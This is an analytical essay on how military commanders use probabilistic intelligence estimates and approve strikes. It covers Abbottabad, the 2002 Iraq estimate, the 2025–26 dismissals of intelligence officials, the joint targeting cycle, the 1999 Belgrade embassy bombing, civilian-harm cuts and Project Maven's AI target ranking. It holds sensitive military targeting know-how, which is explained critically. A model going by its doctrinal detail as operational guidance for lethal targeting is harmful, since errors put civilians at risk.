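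A commander interferes with an estimate when he sends it back until "likely" becomes "very likely", or lets the staff see which answer he wants. The probability he receives then partly reflects his own wishes, and he is treating them as evidence. If he disagrees with the staff's estimate, he should act on his own judgment and leave theirs unchanged in the record.

The intrusion is harder to notice when somebody sets a rule about what to pass on. If a section chief tells analysts to forward only judgements that are at least 80 per cent likely, the chief has decided that a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good, and the commander may never learn that anyone made that choice. The minimum score a possible target needs before a targeting program displays it has the same effect.

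The formula leaves out the option of waiting, and responsiveness matters to that choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine analysts who put the chance that bin Laden is in a compound at 70 per cent. In one version, they have used up their sources, and another month of study is equally likely to leave the estimate at 60, 70 or 80 per cent. In the other, the coming month brings a 35 per cent chance of proving he is there, a 15 per cent chance of proving he is not, and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing.

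A president whose threshold is 75 per cent should not act today in either version. If the sources are exhausted, waiting helps only if the estimate rises to 80 per cent, and the average benefit is about 7 per cent of B. If proof may be on its way, the benefit is 35 per cent of B. He has to weigh the benefit against the risk that the target leaves while he waits.

### Where the law overrides the sum

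Under the formula, a commander should attack even on weak evidence if the possible gain is large enough. If a commander judged the benefit of killing an enemy leader to be nineteen times the harm of killing a stranger by mistake, he would attack whenever the chance that the target was the leader exceeded 5 per cent.

The law of war forbids this reasoning. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual.

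A commander therefore cannot use the value of a target to offset doubt about who somebody is. The protocol sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so two honest officers with the same 85 per cent estimate may disagree about whether they can attack. Even when the evidence establishes that the target is military, the commander still has to take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians. The formula is useful mainly for decisions such as moving a reserve, and for showing when a lawful attack is still a bad idea.

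### The Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011, American intelligence officers were watching a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, after following a man they suspected had been bin Laden's courier. The evidence fitted bin Laden, but it also fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Officials discussed it in about 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings with President Obama.

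Friedman and Zeckhauser rely on journalists' accounts of these meetings, chiefly Mark Bowden's. At a discussion in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the odds as high as 95 per cent. Most people seemed to be near 80 per cent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. The lowest figure, which accounts give as 30 or 40 per cent, came from a "red team" ordered to argue against the case.

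Obama complained that this left him more confused instead of more certain. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he settled on odds of about 50/50. *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that reading, based on Obama's later remark that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty. The difference matters for the decision because at 50 per cent, the raid was worth ordering only if the harm from failure would be smaller than the benefit of success, while at 69 per cent, the harm could be more than twice the benefit.

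Friedman and Zeckhauser average the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent to get 69 per cent. They would give less weight to the red team, whose job was to be sceptical, and they note that the team leader may have been too sure because of his or her closeness to the hunt. They argue that analysts should have done this weighing before the meeting and given the president one figure, since he was not trained to do it and did not know everyone in the room.

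Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40. The average is 35 per cent, but somebody who knew both facts should think an attack more likely than either analyst does. If the two signs are independent, Bayes' theorem gives about 84 per cent. Averaging here is the opposite of the mistake at the river, where the staff counted a single sighting as two.

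By Morell's account, the officials who disagreed over Abbottabad had all seen the same intelligence, and their estimates differed because of their past experience. He had worked on the faulty 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons, which had made him wary of building on partial evidence. Giving the president only the average, 69 per cent, would have hidden the reason for the disagreement. That reason was useful to the president, because another month of photographs may narrow a disagreement about facts but will do little to settle one that comes from past experience. The best report would probably have given him the average along with a sentence on why the officials differed.

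Obama ordered the raid, and in early May American troops found and killed bin Laden. The outcome does not show that the 95 per cent estimate was more accurate than the 60 per cent one, since things with a 60 per cent chance happen often. A raid carried different risks from bombing the compound, because the troops would see who was inside. Commanders who cannot change p can often change C by choosing another method.

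### Dissent in the Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and expressed high confidence that its weapons programmes were continuing. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

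The estimate contained dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which employs the government's experts on uranium enrichment, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enrichment, although it agreed with the majority that the nuclear programme had restarted. Both were right about the tubes, but readers who stopped at the main judgements could miss their dissents.

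The same month, the government released an unclassified paper that left out much of the doubt. Many statements that began "we judge" in the secret version became plain assertions. The paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their departments. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these changes for misrepresenting what the agencies thought.

High confidence did not prevent the error, because the agencies shared the expectations that misled their analysts. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, traces the error to the assumption that Saddam Hussein would plausibly want such weapons. Agreement among agencies is weak support for a judgement if they all began from the same belief.

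Whether the White House pushed the analysts is still in dispute. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured them to change their judgements, though several Democrats on the committee thought its inquiry had missed the pressure of the months before the war. A presidential commission agreed with the committee's finding in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt about the accepted view. Such a climate can change judgements without anyone giving an order, so investigators who look only for orders will miss its effect.

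Agencies concluded that they should encourage dissent and show it. ODNI now requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies.

### Officials removed after disputed assessments

The rule faced a hard test in 2025. In January the White House aide Stephen Miller asked for a joint assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The administration wanted to deport alleged members under the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime law, and its legal case depended on whether Venezuela's government directed the gang. In February the National Intelligence Council reported that Venezuela's government most likely did not. President Trump invoked the law on 15 March.

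The New York Times then reported the council's finding. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" the assessment. On 3 April he wrote that it needed rewriting so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. Emily Harding compiled this chronology from press reports of leaked emails for CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request*. An ODNI spokesperson called the New York Times story about the emails "false and fabricated".

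Harding, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also gives an innocent explanation. More than a month had passed, immigration officers and the FBI had interviewed more detained migrants, and officials may properly ask analysts to look again. Such a request becomes pressure when the official also tells analysts what answer to reach. Joe Kent's reported reason for the request, protecting the president, is difficult to reconcile with the innocent explanation.

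The council's final memo, dated 7 April, largely repeated its first conclusion. The FBI agreed that Venezuela's government did not direct the gang but, based partly on those interviews, thought some officials were helping members to migrate. Most agencies distrusted the interviews because detainees had reasons to say what their questioners wanted. The memo included half a page on this disagreement and a list of signs that would change the council's mind. In a separate memo, which the Miami Herald described, the FBI called its view "likely" and gave it "medium confidence" because of limited access to sources.

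The wording was less careful than the procedure. In *Venezuela* (2025), the National Intelligence Council wrote that Venezuela's leaders "probably sometimes" tolerated the gang, which gives a probability without specifying how often they did so. It also used "highly unlikely", which is in neither of ODNI's two sets of probability terms.

ODNI released the memo in May in response to a records request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years in intelligence. Her office said they opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (Klepper, 2025). ODNI officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined the president's agenda, according to *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers'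 on National Intelligence Council* (Colorado Politics, 2025). New administrations often replace senior officials, but Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence for the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

A second case was closer to a commander's daily work. After American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the DIA estimated that the strikes had set the programme back only a few months, while Trump was saying they had obliterated the sites. The estimate was preliminary, and the agency had limited confidence in it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth fires director of Defense Intelligence Agency*. Such an estimate may well change within weeks, and a leader has good reason to ask for a better one.

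In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse*, by Strobel, Robertson and Lamothe, reported "loss of confidence", the only reason that reached the press. Hegseth had used the same phrase for other senior officers who had nothing to do with the Iran estimate, so the timing does not prove that the estimate led to Kruse's dismissal. The Associated Press' *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran* connects the two events in its headline but cites no official statement linking them. Intelligence staffs in the field write the same kind of damage estimate after every strike, and a J-2 who has read the headlines may not care whether the estimate was the real reason.

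CIA director John Ratcliffe also ordered staff to retract or revise 19 finished reports to remove bias, after an outside advisory board had reviewed hundreds. A former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence report examined the three that the CIA published and found clear judgements, cited sources and no policy advice, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The three are a small sample, and the CIA chose which ones to publish.

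Julia Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and the loss of security clearances have taught analysts that only silence keeps a job safe. Curlee briefed a vice president and served on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump. She witnessed some of these events and is critical of them. Her claim would be easier to test if agencies routinely scored their forecasts, because frightened analysts should become less accurate on the subjects their superiors care about.

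Analysts under pressure can turn to the ODNI ombudsman, who must operate independently and hold no other post but reports to one of the director's deputies. This is awkward if the complaint is about the director's own staff.

The other safeguard is a second agency with a different boss, and it also weakened in 2026. The CIA stopped contributing to some of the National Intelligence Council's assessments, including some on the war with Iran, after a long quarrel with Gabbard's office over access to secrets, according to unnamed officials cited in Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*. An ODNI spokeswoman said the agencies still worked together every day. In June Gabbard's acting successor, Bill Pulte, dismissed six political appointees and sent 45 career officials back to their home agencies, according to Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Trump's acting chief of national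 intelligence fires 6 political appointees*. If the CIA contributes nothing to an assessment, the reader cannot tell from the finished text whether the agency would have disagreed.

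## From an assessment to an approved strike

A commander learns from an assessment what the enemy is probably doing. Planning an attack requires more specific information, such as which building to hit, exactly where it stands and who lives next to it. American headquarters produce this information through a six-phase process called the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which a newer edition replaced in 2024, describes the cycle in detail.

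Suppose the commander at the river wants to destroy the brigade's bridging equipment before the brigade can use it. The staff's two leads are the old database entry for the bridging company's barracks and the villager's sighting of vehicles in a wood. The staff can plan a strike on the barracks step by step because the barracks will still be there next week, but the vehicles may leave within the hour.

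### Who does what in the six phases

A joint force consists of components, such as its air and land forces, whose commanders answer to the joint force commander. The phases can overlap, and the staff often return to an earlier one.

| Phase | Who proposes | Who checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Planners and intelligence analysts | The President and defence secretary, whose guidance sets the limits | Joint force commander |
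| 2. Target development | Components, national agencies, the commander's staff | Intelligence agencies, if asked; a validation board | Joint force commander or a delegate |
| 3. Matching weapons to targets | Weapons specialists | Certified staff who estimate civilian harm | Component commander |
| 4. Decision and assignment of forces | Component planners | Intelligence agencies, which may repeat earlier concerns | Joint force commander |
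| 5. Mission planning and attack | The units assigned | Crews and controllers, who confirm the target | Commanders on the scene, within their orders |
| 6. Assessment of the attack | Components | Intelligence and operations staffs | Joint force commander, on whether to attack again |

The joint force commander sets the direction in phase 1 and approves a list of targets in phase 4. Between those phases, other people establish most of the facts about each target.

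### Building a target

Target development means establishing what a person, place or object is and why the force may attack it. The Joint Chiefs want staffs to begin with the enemy's systems rather than a list of buildings. The system for crossing the river includes the bridge sections, the lorries that carry them, the engineers who assemble them and the fuel they use.

Specialists called targeteers ask how much each part matters to the enemy and how easily an attack could disable it. One of their measures is cushion, the amount of damage the enemy can absorb and still carry on. If the brigade has twelve bridge sections and needs eight to span the river, it can lose four without changing its plans. A strike that destroys three would put people at risk without stopping the crossing. Another measure is recuperation, the time the enemy needs to replace what it has lost. The staff use it to estimate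 when they might have to attack again.

Each proposed target gets an electronic folder for its intelligence, legal notes and coordinates. For precision weapons, a certified analyst measures the aimpoint in three dimensions. The target starts as a nomination and becomes a candidate once the folder meets a set standard. After validation, it goes on the joint target list if the force may attack it without special conditions, or on the restricted target list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

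Components then choose targets from both lists for a set period. The staff rank these choices in a single list and draw a line where they expect to run out of aircraft and weapons.

### Vetting and validation

In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the information supporting a target is accurate. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional but want commanders to request it for targets that the staff could easily mislabel or that may serve both civilians and the military. They argue that vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave too little time for the risky ones. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer and still assumes all the risk of the strike.

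The argument is reasonable because analysts are scarce, but it assumes that staff know in advance which labels are doubtful. A barracks in a military database looks like an easy case, even if the entry is four months old. The most dangerous record may be one that nobody doubts, as was reportedly the case before the strike on the school at Minab.

Validation checks whether attacking the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board or similar body does this for planned targets, and it normally relies on the target folder for the target's identity. If the folder describes the barracks of a bridging company, the board has good reason to approve the target. If the company has since moved out and displaced families have moved in, the same reasoning from the outdated folder leads the board to the wrong conclusion.

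The agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if much time has passed since validation. They may also object that the strike would deprive them of information, for example by destroying a radio station whose messages they intercept.

### Protected places and civilian harm

The no-strike list records places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. The list may also include places for political reasons, so Germany attached a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) to make clear that attacking a listed place does not always break the law. Omissions from the list matter more for civilians. A school missing from the list keeps its legal protection, but a planner who searches the list will not find it.

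In phase 3, weapons specialists work out which weapons could disable the target. Certified staff then estimate how many civilians each option might kill or injure and what else it might damage. Planners use the results to recommend changes that reduce the harm, such as a different weapon. The Joint Chiefs warn that an estimate is valid only under the conditions assumed in making it, and that the decision to strike should not rest on a number alone.

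The estimate also starts from the target as the folder describes it, and this can hide the largest risk. Let p be the probability that the folder is right, h the expected number of civilian deaths if it is right, and H the number if it is wrong. The expected number of deaths is then

ph + (1 − p)H.

Suppose the staff are 95 per cent sure that the bridging company still uses the barracks. They expect one civilian death if it does and 100 if displaced families live there. The formula gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six deaths, while the commander's briefing shows one. A small chance of a wrong label can therefore matter more than the care taken in choosing the weapon. The law may forbid the attack anyway while there is doubt about who uses the barracks.

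Critics have also questioned the estimates. The trade publication Defense Daily quoted an argument that overestimates stop strikes needlessly and underestimates need correcting because civilians die. The Pentagon maintained that its method was rigorous and updated with data from past strikes.

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher approval, is also disputed. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such a number forces officers to discuss which civilian losses are acceptable. But a commander may come to treat any number below the limit as approved in advance.

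### Legal review and the commander's approval

Military lawyers take part at every level of command, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). They ask whether the target contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building's past use as a barracks is therefore not enough. They also ask whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with that advantage, and whether the force has done everything feasible to verify the target.

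Lawyers usually depend on the same target folder as everyone else, so if its information is outdated, their review will probably miss the error too. Just Security therefore argues that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify. A lawyer may not be able to interpret a satellite image, but can ask when it was taken.

Who may approve the strike also depends on the earlier work. In phase 1 the commander states which powers he delegates. Plans and rules of engagement define some targets as sensitive, and only the defence secretary or the President may approve an attack on them. The criteria include a high risk of civilian harm, diplomatic damage, environmental hazards and public anger. If the folder wrongly lists a shelter as a barracks, the harm estimate will be too low, and the strike may never reach the senior officials who would have examined it most closely.

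Governments can also change the rank required to approve a strike. More than a dozen current and former national security staff, nearly all anonymous, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that the Trump administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets.

At the approval stage, component planners show the joint force commander the ranked list and explain their choices. Their files summarise each target, the weapon options, the expected civilian harm and the chance that the weapon will reach the target. The commander can approve, reject or change the list. He is well placed to judge whether destroying a barracks is worth a dozen bombs.

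By the time a strike comes up for approval, others have measured the coordinates, accepted the label and chosen which images to rely on. They have also either advised on whether to ask for vetting or never raised it. John Hamre, then US deputy defence secretary, told a House committee that officials did not normally question a target's location during approval (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He was explaining how the wrong building had passed every review.

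### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed people inside. The crew had orders to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav war effort. The headquarters was the only target the CIA picked during the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

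George Tenet, the CIA director, explained the error to the same committee in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). His officers had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates, and none of the three maps they used marked the directorate. In mid-April an intelligence officer estimated its position with intersection and resection, which soldiers learn for working out positions from known points. These methods give only an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim bombs from the air. The building the officer chose was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

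The search for protected places nearby should have caught the mistake. The officers checked several databases, but all of them still listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had visited the new building since. Satellite images showed no flags or other markings.

Tenet explained that the agencies built their databases to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. Staff saw updating the databases as unrewarding work and often dropped it first when resources were short.

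The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the location. The folder contained no warning, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate. They compared the folder's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target. The match showed only that somebody had copied the coordinates correctly.

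Extra reviewers add less protection when they all rely on the same source. Suppose five reviewers each catch four out of five wrong locations. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss an error is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same database and it is wrong, they all miss the error, and adding a sixth reviewer who uses it does not help.

One intelligence officer doubted the target, which he had heard of by chance. He remembered information from a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He was away for training on 6 and 7 May and had not managed to pass it on.

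When he returned to his office on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was due that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to, and another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. According to Tenet, staff in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. His concerns never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the strike.

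Tenet and Hamre disagreed about whose mistake it was. Tenet treated it as an intelligence failure and accepted responsibility for that part. Hamre answered that the Defense Department drops the bombs, so the error was ultimately the department's. They disagreed because of how a headquarters divides its work. CIA officers had made the mistake, but the department ran the process that should have caught it.

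Hamre also defended the system with figures. American forces had attacked more than 900 targets, and he knew of no other case in which they had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. But he listed 30 incidents of unintended damage, and investigators had not yet decided whether human error or faulty equipment had caused 14 of them. His claim that the system worked for 99.9 per cent of targets was therefore premature.

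Both men proposed ways to show doubts to the people who approve strikes. Hamre suggested that the folder should describe how the analyst had located the target, with higher standards for offices in cities than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries. Tenet wanted target proposals to state how confident the analysts were in the location and why. His officers would also start reporting whenever a foreign embassy moved. Under both proposals, the approving officials would have had to ask better questions about the building but would not have had to find it themselves.

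### When a target appears suddenly

A strike on the bridging vehicles in the wood cannot wait for a board. The Joint Chiefs call the process for such cases dynamic targeting, and it usually takes place within the current 24 hours of operations. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A drone detects the vehicles, its crew confirm what they are and exactly where, and a sensor follows them if they move. The staff then choose a weapon, check the restrictions and get approval. Another crew fires, and the staff assess the damage.

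The legal requirements do not change. In the "target" step, staff still have to check the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm and validate the target, but these checks become much less thorough.

- The folder may contain less detail, because the staff need only enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.
- Operations staff validate the target themselves instead of sending it to a board.
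- Intelligence agencies will seldom have time to vet it.
- Approval may come from whichever command post has the best picture of the situation, if the joint force commander has arranged this beforehand.

An aircraft that carries both cameras and weapons may complete most of the process alone. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much commanders shorten each check, because the services' detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

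Commanders can recover some of the lost time by preparing. Only the joint force commander may designate a time-sensitive target, such as a mobile missile launcher, and he should decide in advance how much risk to civilians and to his own troops he will accept to destroy it.

The Joint Chiefs give an example from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in 2003. A task force used intercepts, informants and images to learn a target's habits, while other teams warned villagers by radio and posters to avoid the area. When intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village on the night of 16 September, the staff used images to assess the risk to civilians. A gunship crew then identified the target, received clearance and fired, killing eight enemy fighters by the force's own count. Army officers wrote this account of a success, but it shows how many checks a force can finish before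 the target appears.

A sudden strike can go wrong even when the crew can see what they are firing at. In 2015 an American gunship fired for more than an hour at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. ProPublica reported that military investigators found several human and technical errors had led the strike team to mistake the building for a Taliban target.

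Expectations can also mislead a drone crew. Suppose a crew expect to find bridging equipment near a river and watch men load long metal frames onto a lorry. The frames could be parts of a bridge or scaffolding for a farm building. When the lorry drives towards the river, the crew take this as confirmation, although a builder might use the same road. Each new observation seems to strengthen the case, but the crew are interpreting them all through the same assumption. Analysts with a week to work might look for a builder's yard nearby.

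Planned strikes have the opposite weakness, because everyone may rely on an identification made weeks earlier. Under American doctrine, crews and controllers should confirm a planned target again during the mission. Italy recorded a narrower view in NATO's manual, that identifying the target at this stage is always required only for sudden targets. A missile launched at the barracks from hundreds of kilometres away has no crew to notice washing on a line.

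### Kabul and the civilian harm programme

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, apologised and promised that the department would try to learn from the "horrible mistake".

Pressure for change had been building for years. In a single week of March 2017, American operations killed around 50 people at a mosque in Syria, 40 in a Syrian school full of displaced families and more than 100 in a collapsed building in Mosul. RAND, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, later found that commanders in the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa had too often lacked a full picture of conditions on the ground and too often dismissed reports of civilian deaths.

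The Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022. It had about 200 staff, with roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon and others at the headquarters that ran the most sensitive operations. Before an attack, they were to map where civilians lived and moved, analyse the risks and check the no-strike list. Afterwards, they were to help investigate reports of harm and build the findings into training. Because they were also to keep the record of protected places up to date, the programme would have put specialists at the stages where the process failed before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

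The Trump administration cut the programme in 2025. Former staff told ProPublica in March 2026 that about 90 per cent of it was gone, leaving no more than one adviser at most commands. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, though it refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. The centre still exists because the department cannot formally close it without Congress. The Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's questions. One of the main sources, Wes Bryant, lost his post there, so the figures come partly from people with a grievance, but several former staff gave consistent accounts.

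Critics of the programme argue that the law of war and the targeting cycle already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to adapt operations quickly. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the vehicles in the wood, where consulting each additional person takes minutes. It is weaker for the barracks, because advisers map civilian areas and correct the no-strike list before anyone proposes a strike, and an accurate list can save time later.

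Some senior officers also valued the work. According to Bryant's notes, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered reviews of mistaken strikes and changed procedures as a result. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote during his confirmation that commanders saw positive effects, though he was writing to the senators who would vote on his appointment.

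Former officials also say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. That is plausible but hard to test. In Somalia, monitors counted 21 American strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. The administration was loosening its approval rules at the same time, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise, or of any harm to civilians, came from losing the advisers.

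## Software that finds and ranks targets

The Pentagon has cut most of its civilian harm staff, but its spending on software that finds targets is growing. The ceiling on Palantir's contract for Project Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025. Maven began in 2017, after wars in which American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but left in 2018 when its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main partner. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Software can search that much material, but people still have to check whether it has labeled things correctly.

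### From a camera to a ranked list

Suppose a drone circles the wood where the villager reported bridging vehicles. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes most of what happens next, drawing on public demonstrations and Palantir's documents.

The video goes to an image-recognition model. Engineers train such a model on thousands of pictures in which people have boxed and named objects, and adjust it until its boxes and names mostly match the human ones. On new video, it typically produces a box, a label such as "lorry" and a score for how closely the object fits the label. Maven's users see possible targets inside yellow boxes.

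Another program works out where the object is on the ground. In early trials, the Maven team used Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and shows it on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Data fusion then combines the detection with other information about the same place. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024. If the drone films three lorries at 10:04 and an aircraft intercepts an army radio nearby at 10:06, an analyst can see both on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, though this is his impression and not a measurement.

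Deciding that the radio belongs to the lorries is a judgement that can be wrong, because the radio may have belonged to a patrol walking past. A map can also show a four-month-old database entry beside live video, and the entry will look just as current unless the screen displays its date.

An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. Once a target is accepted, the software compares the aircraft and weapons that could hit it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user sees the options with their distance, fuel needs and time to strike, picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Air Force Times reports that a language model inside Maven also ranks the targets by strategic importance.

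How the ranking weighs a target's importance against doubt about its identity does not seem to be public. If the software simply multiplied the chance that a label is right by the target's value to the commander, a lorry with a 30 per cent chance of being a bridging vehicle, worth 10, would score 3 points. A lorry with a 90 per cent chance of carrying ammunition, worth 2, would score 1.8. The first lorry would rank higher even though its label is probably wrong. That order is sensible for sending a drone to take another look but dangerous for attacking, because under the law a target's value does not make up for doubt about what it is.

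Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to get from a target to a strike. Each transfer took time, but some also put the target in front of a person from another section, who could ask where the label came from. A single system such as Maven can still include that person, because it can adjust what people see to their role and clearance. A headquarters could use this to stop the analyst who accepts a label from also ordering the strike, but someone has to set the system up that way.

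### How Maven spread

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, first tried Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 the system was central to how the corps handled targets. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every major US command had licences.

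CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users in 2026. It starts from the 20,000 reported in May 2025 and applies Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so the estimate depends on the seller being right. A firmer figure comes from the Marine Corps, which reported that about 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month last summer. Terrill reports in Military Times that a licence from October 2026 opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves.

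In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The department requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system for the 2027 financial year. Its uses had widened by September, when Stanley was describing work on logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

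### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters of Maven often repeat that 20 people using it can do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for CSET, *Building the Tech Coalition*. Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had matched the performance of the 2003 cell that dealt with urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff.

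Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The team set out to explain how the corps had built the software, not to test it. Probasco gives no target counts, times or error rates with her comparison of the two cells, so a reader cannot tell in what respect they were equal. Many of the interviewees had worked on the project and had reason to be proud of it.

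The corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who hid. The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies helped build the software, and other people collect the data and update the databases, but none of them work in the cell.

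Later accounts add little independent support. CSIS repeats Probasco's words but dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. They also mention an analysis that CSET carried out with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which would be better evidence than interviews if it reports how the laboratory compared the two cells. Maven very probably saves a great deal of labour, since one screen replaced so many, but the hundredfold saving is an estimate by people close to the project.

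Army leaders hope to make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split the work evenly, each would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, assuming each decision needs only one person and nobody takes a break.

### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. But The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* describes the same day as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Given that comparison, the tenfold figure must refer to something narrower than the number of targets hit in a day, perhaps the number a staff can process as they appear.

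Officials also told reporters that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Subtracting the first day's figure leaves about 1,000 for the next three days, or some 330 a day. Both totals are minimums, so the real drop may have been smaller. Still, a slower pace after the first day is what one would expect if planners had prepared many of the targets before the war and had weeks to check them.

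Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, says that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). CSIS cites her book for an unnamed official's statement that language models made targeting five times faster. The two figures agree, but both come through Manson and may have a single origin. A target that the system has processed has not necessarily been attacked.

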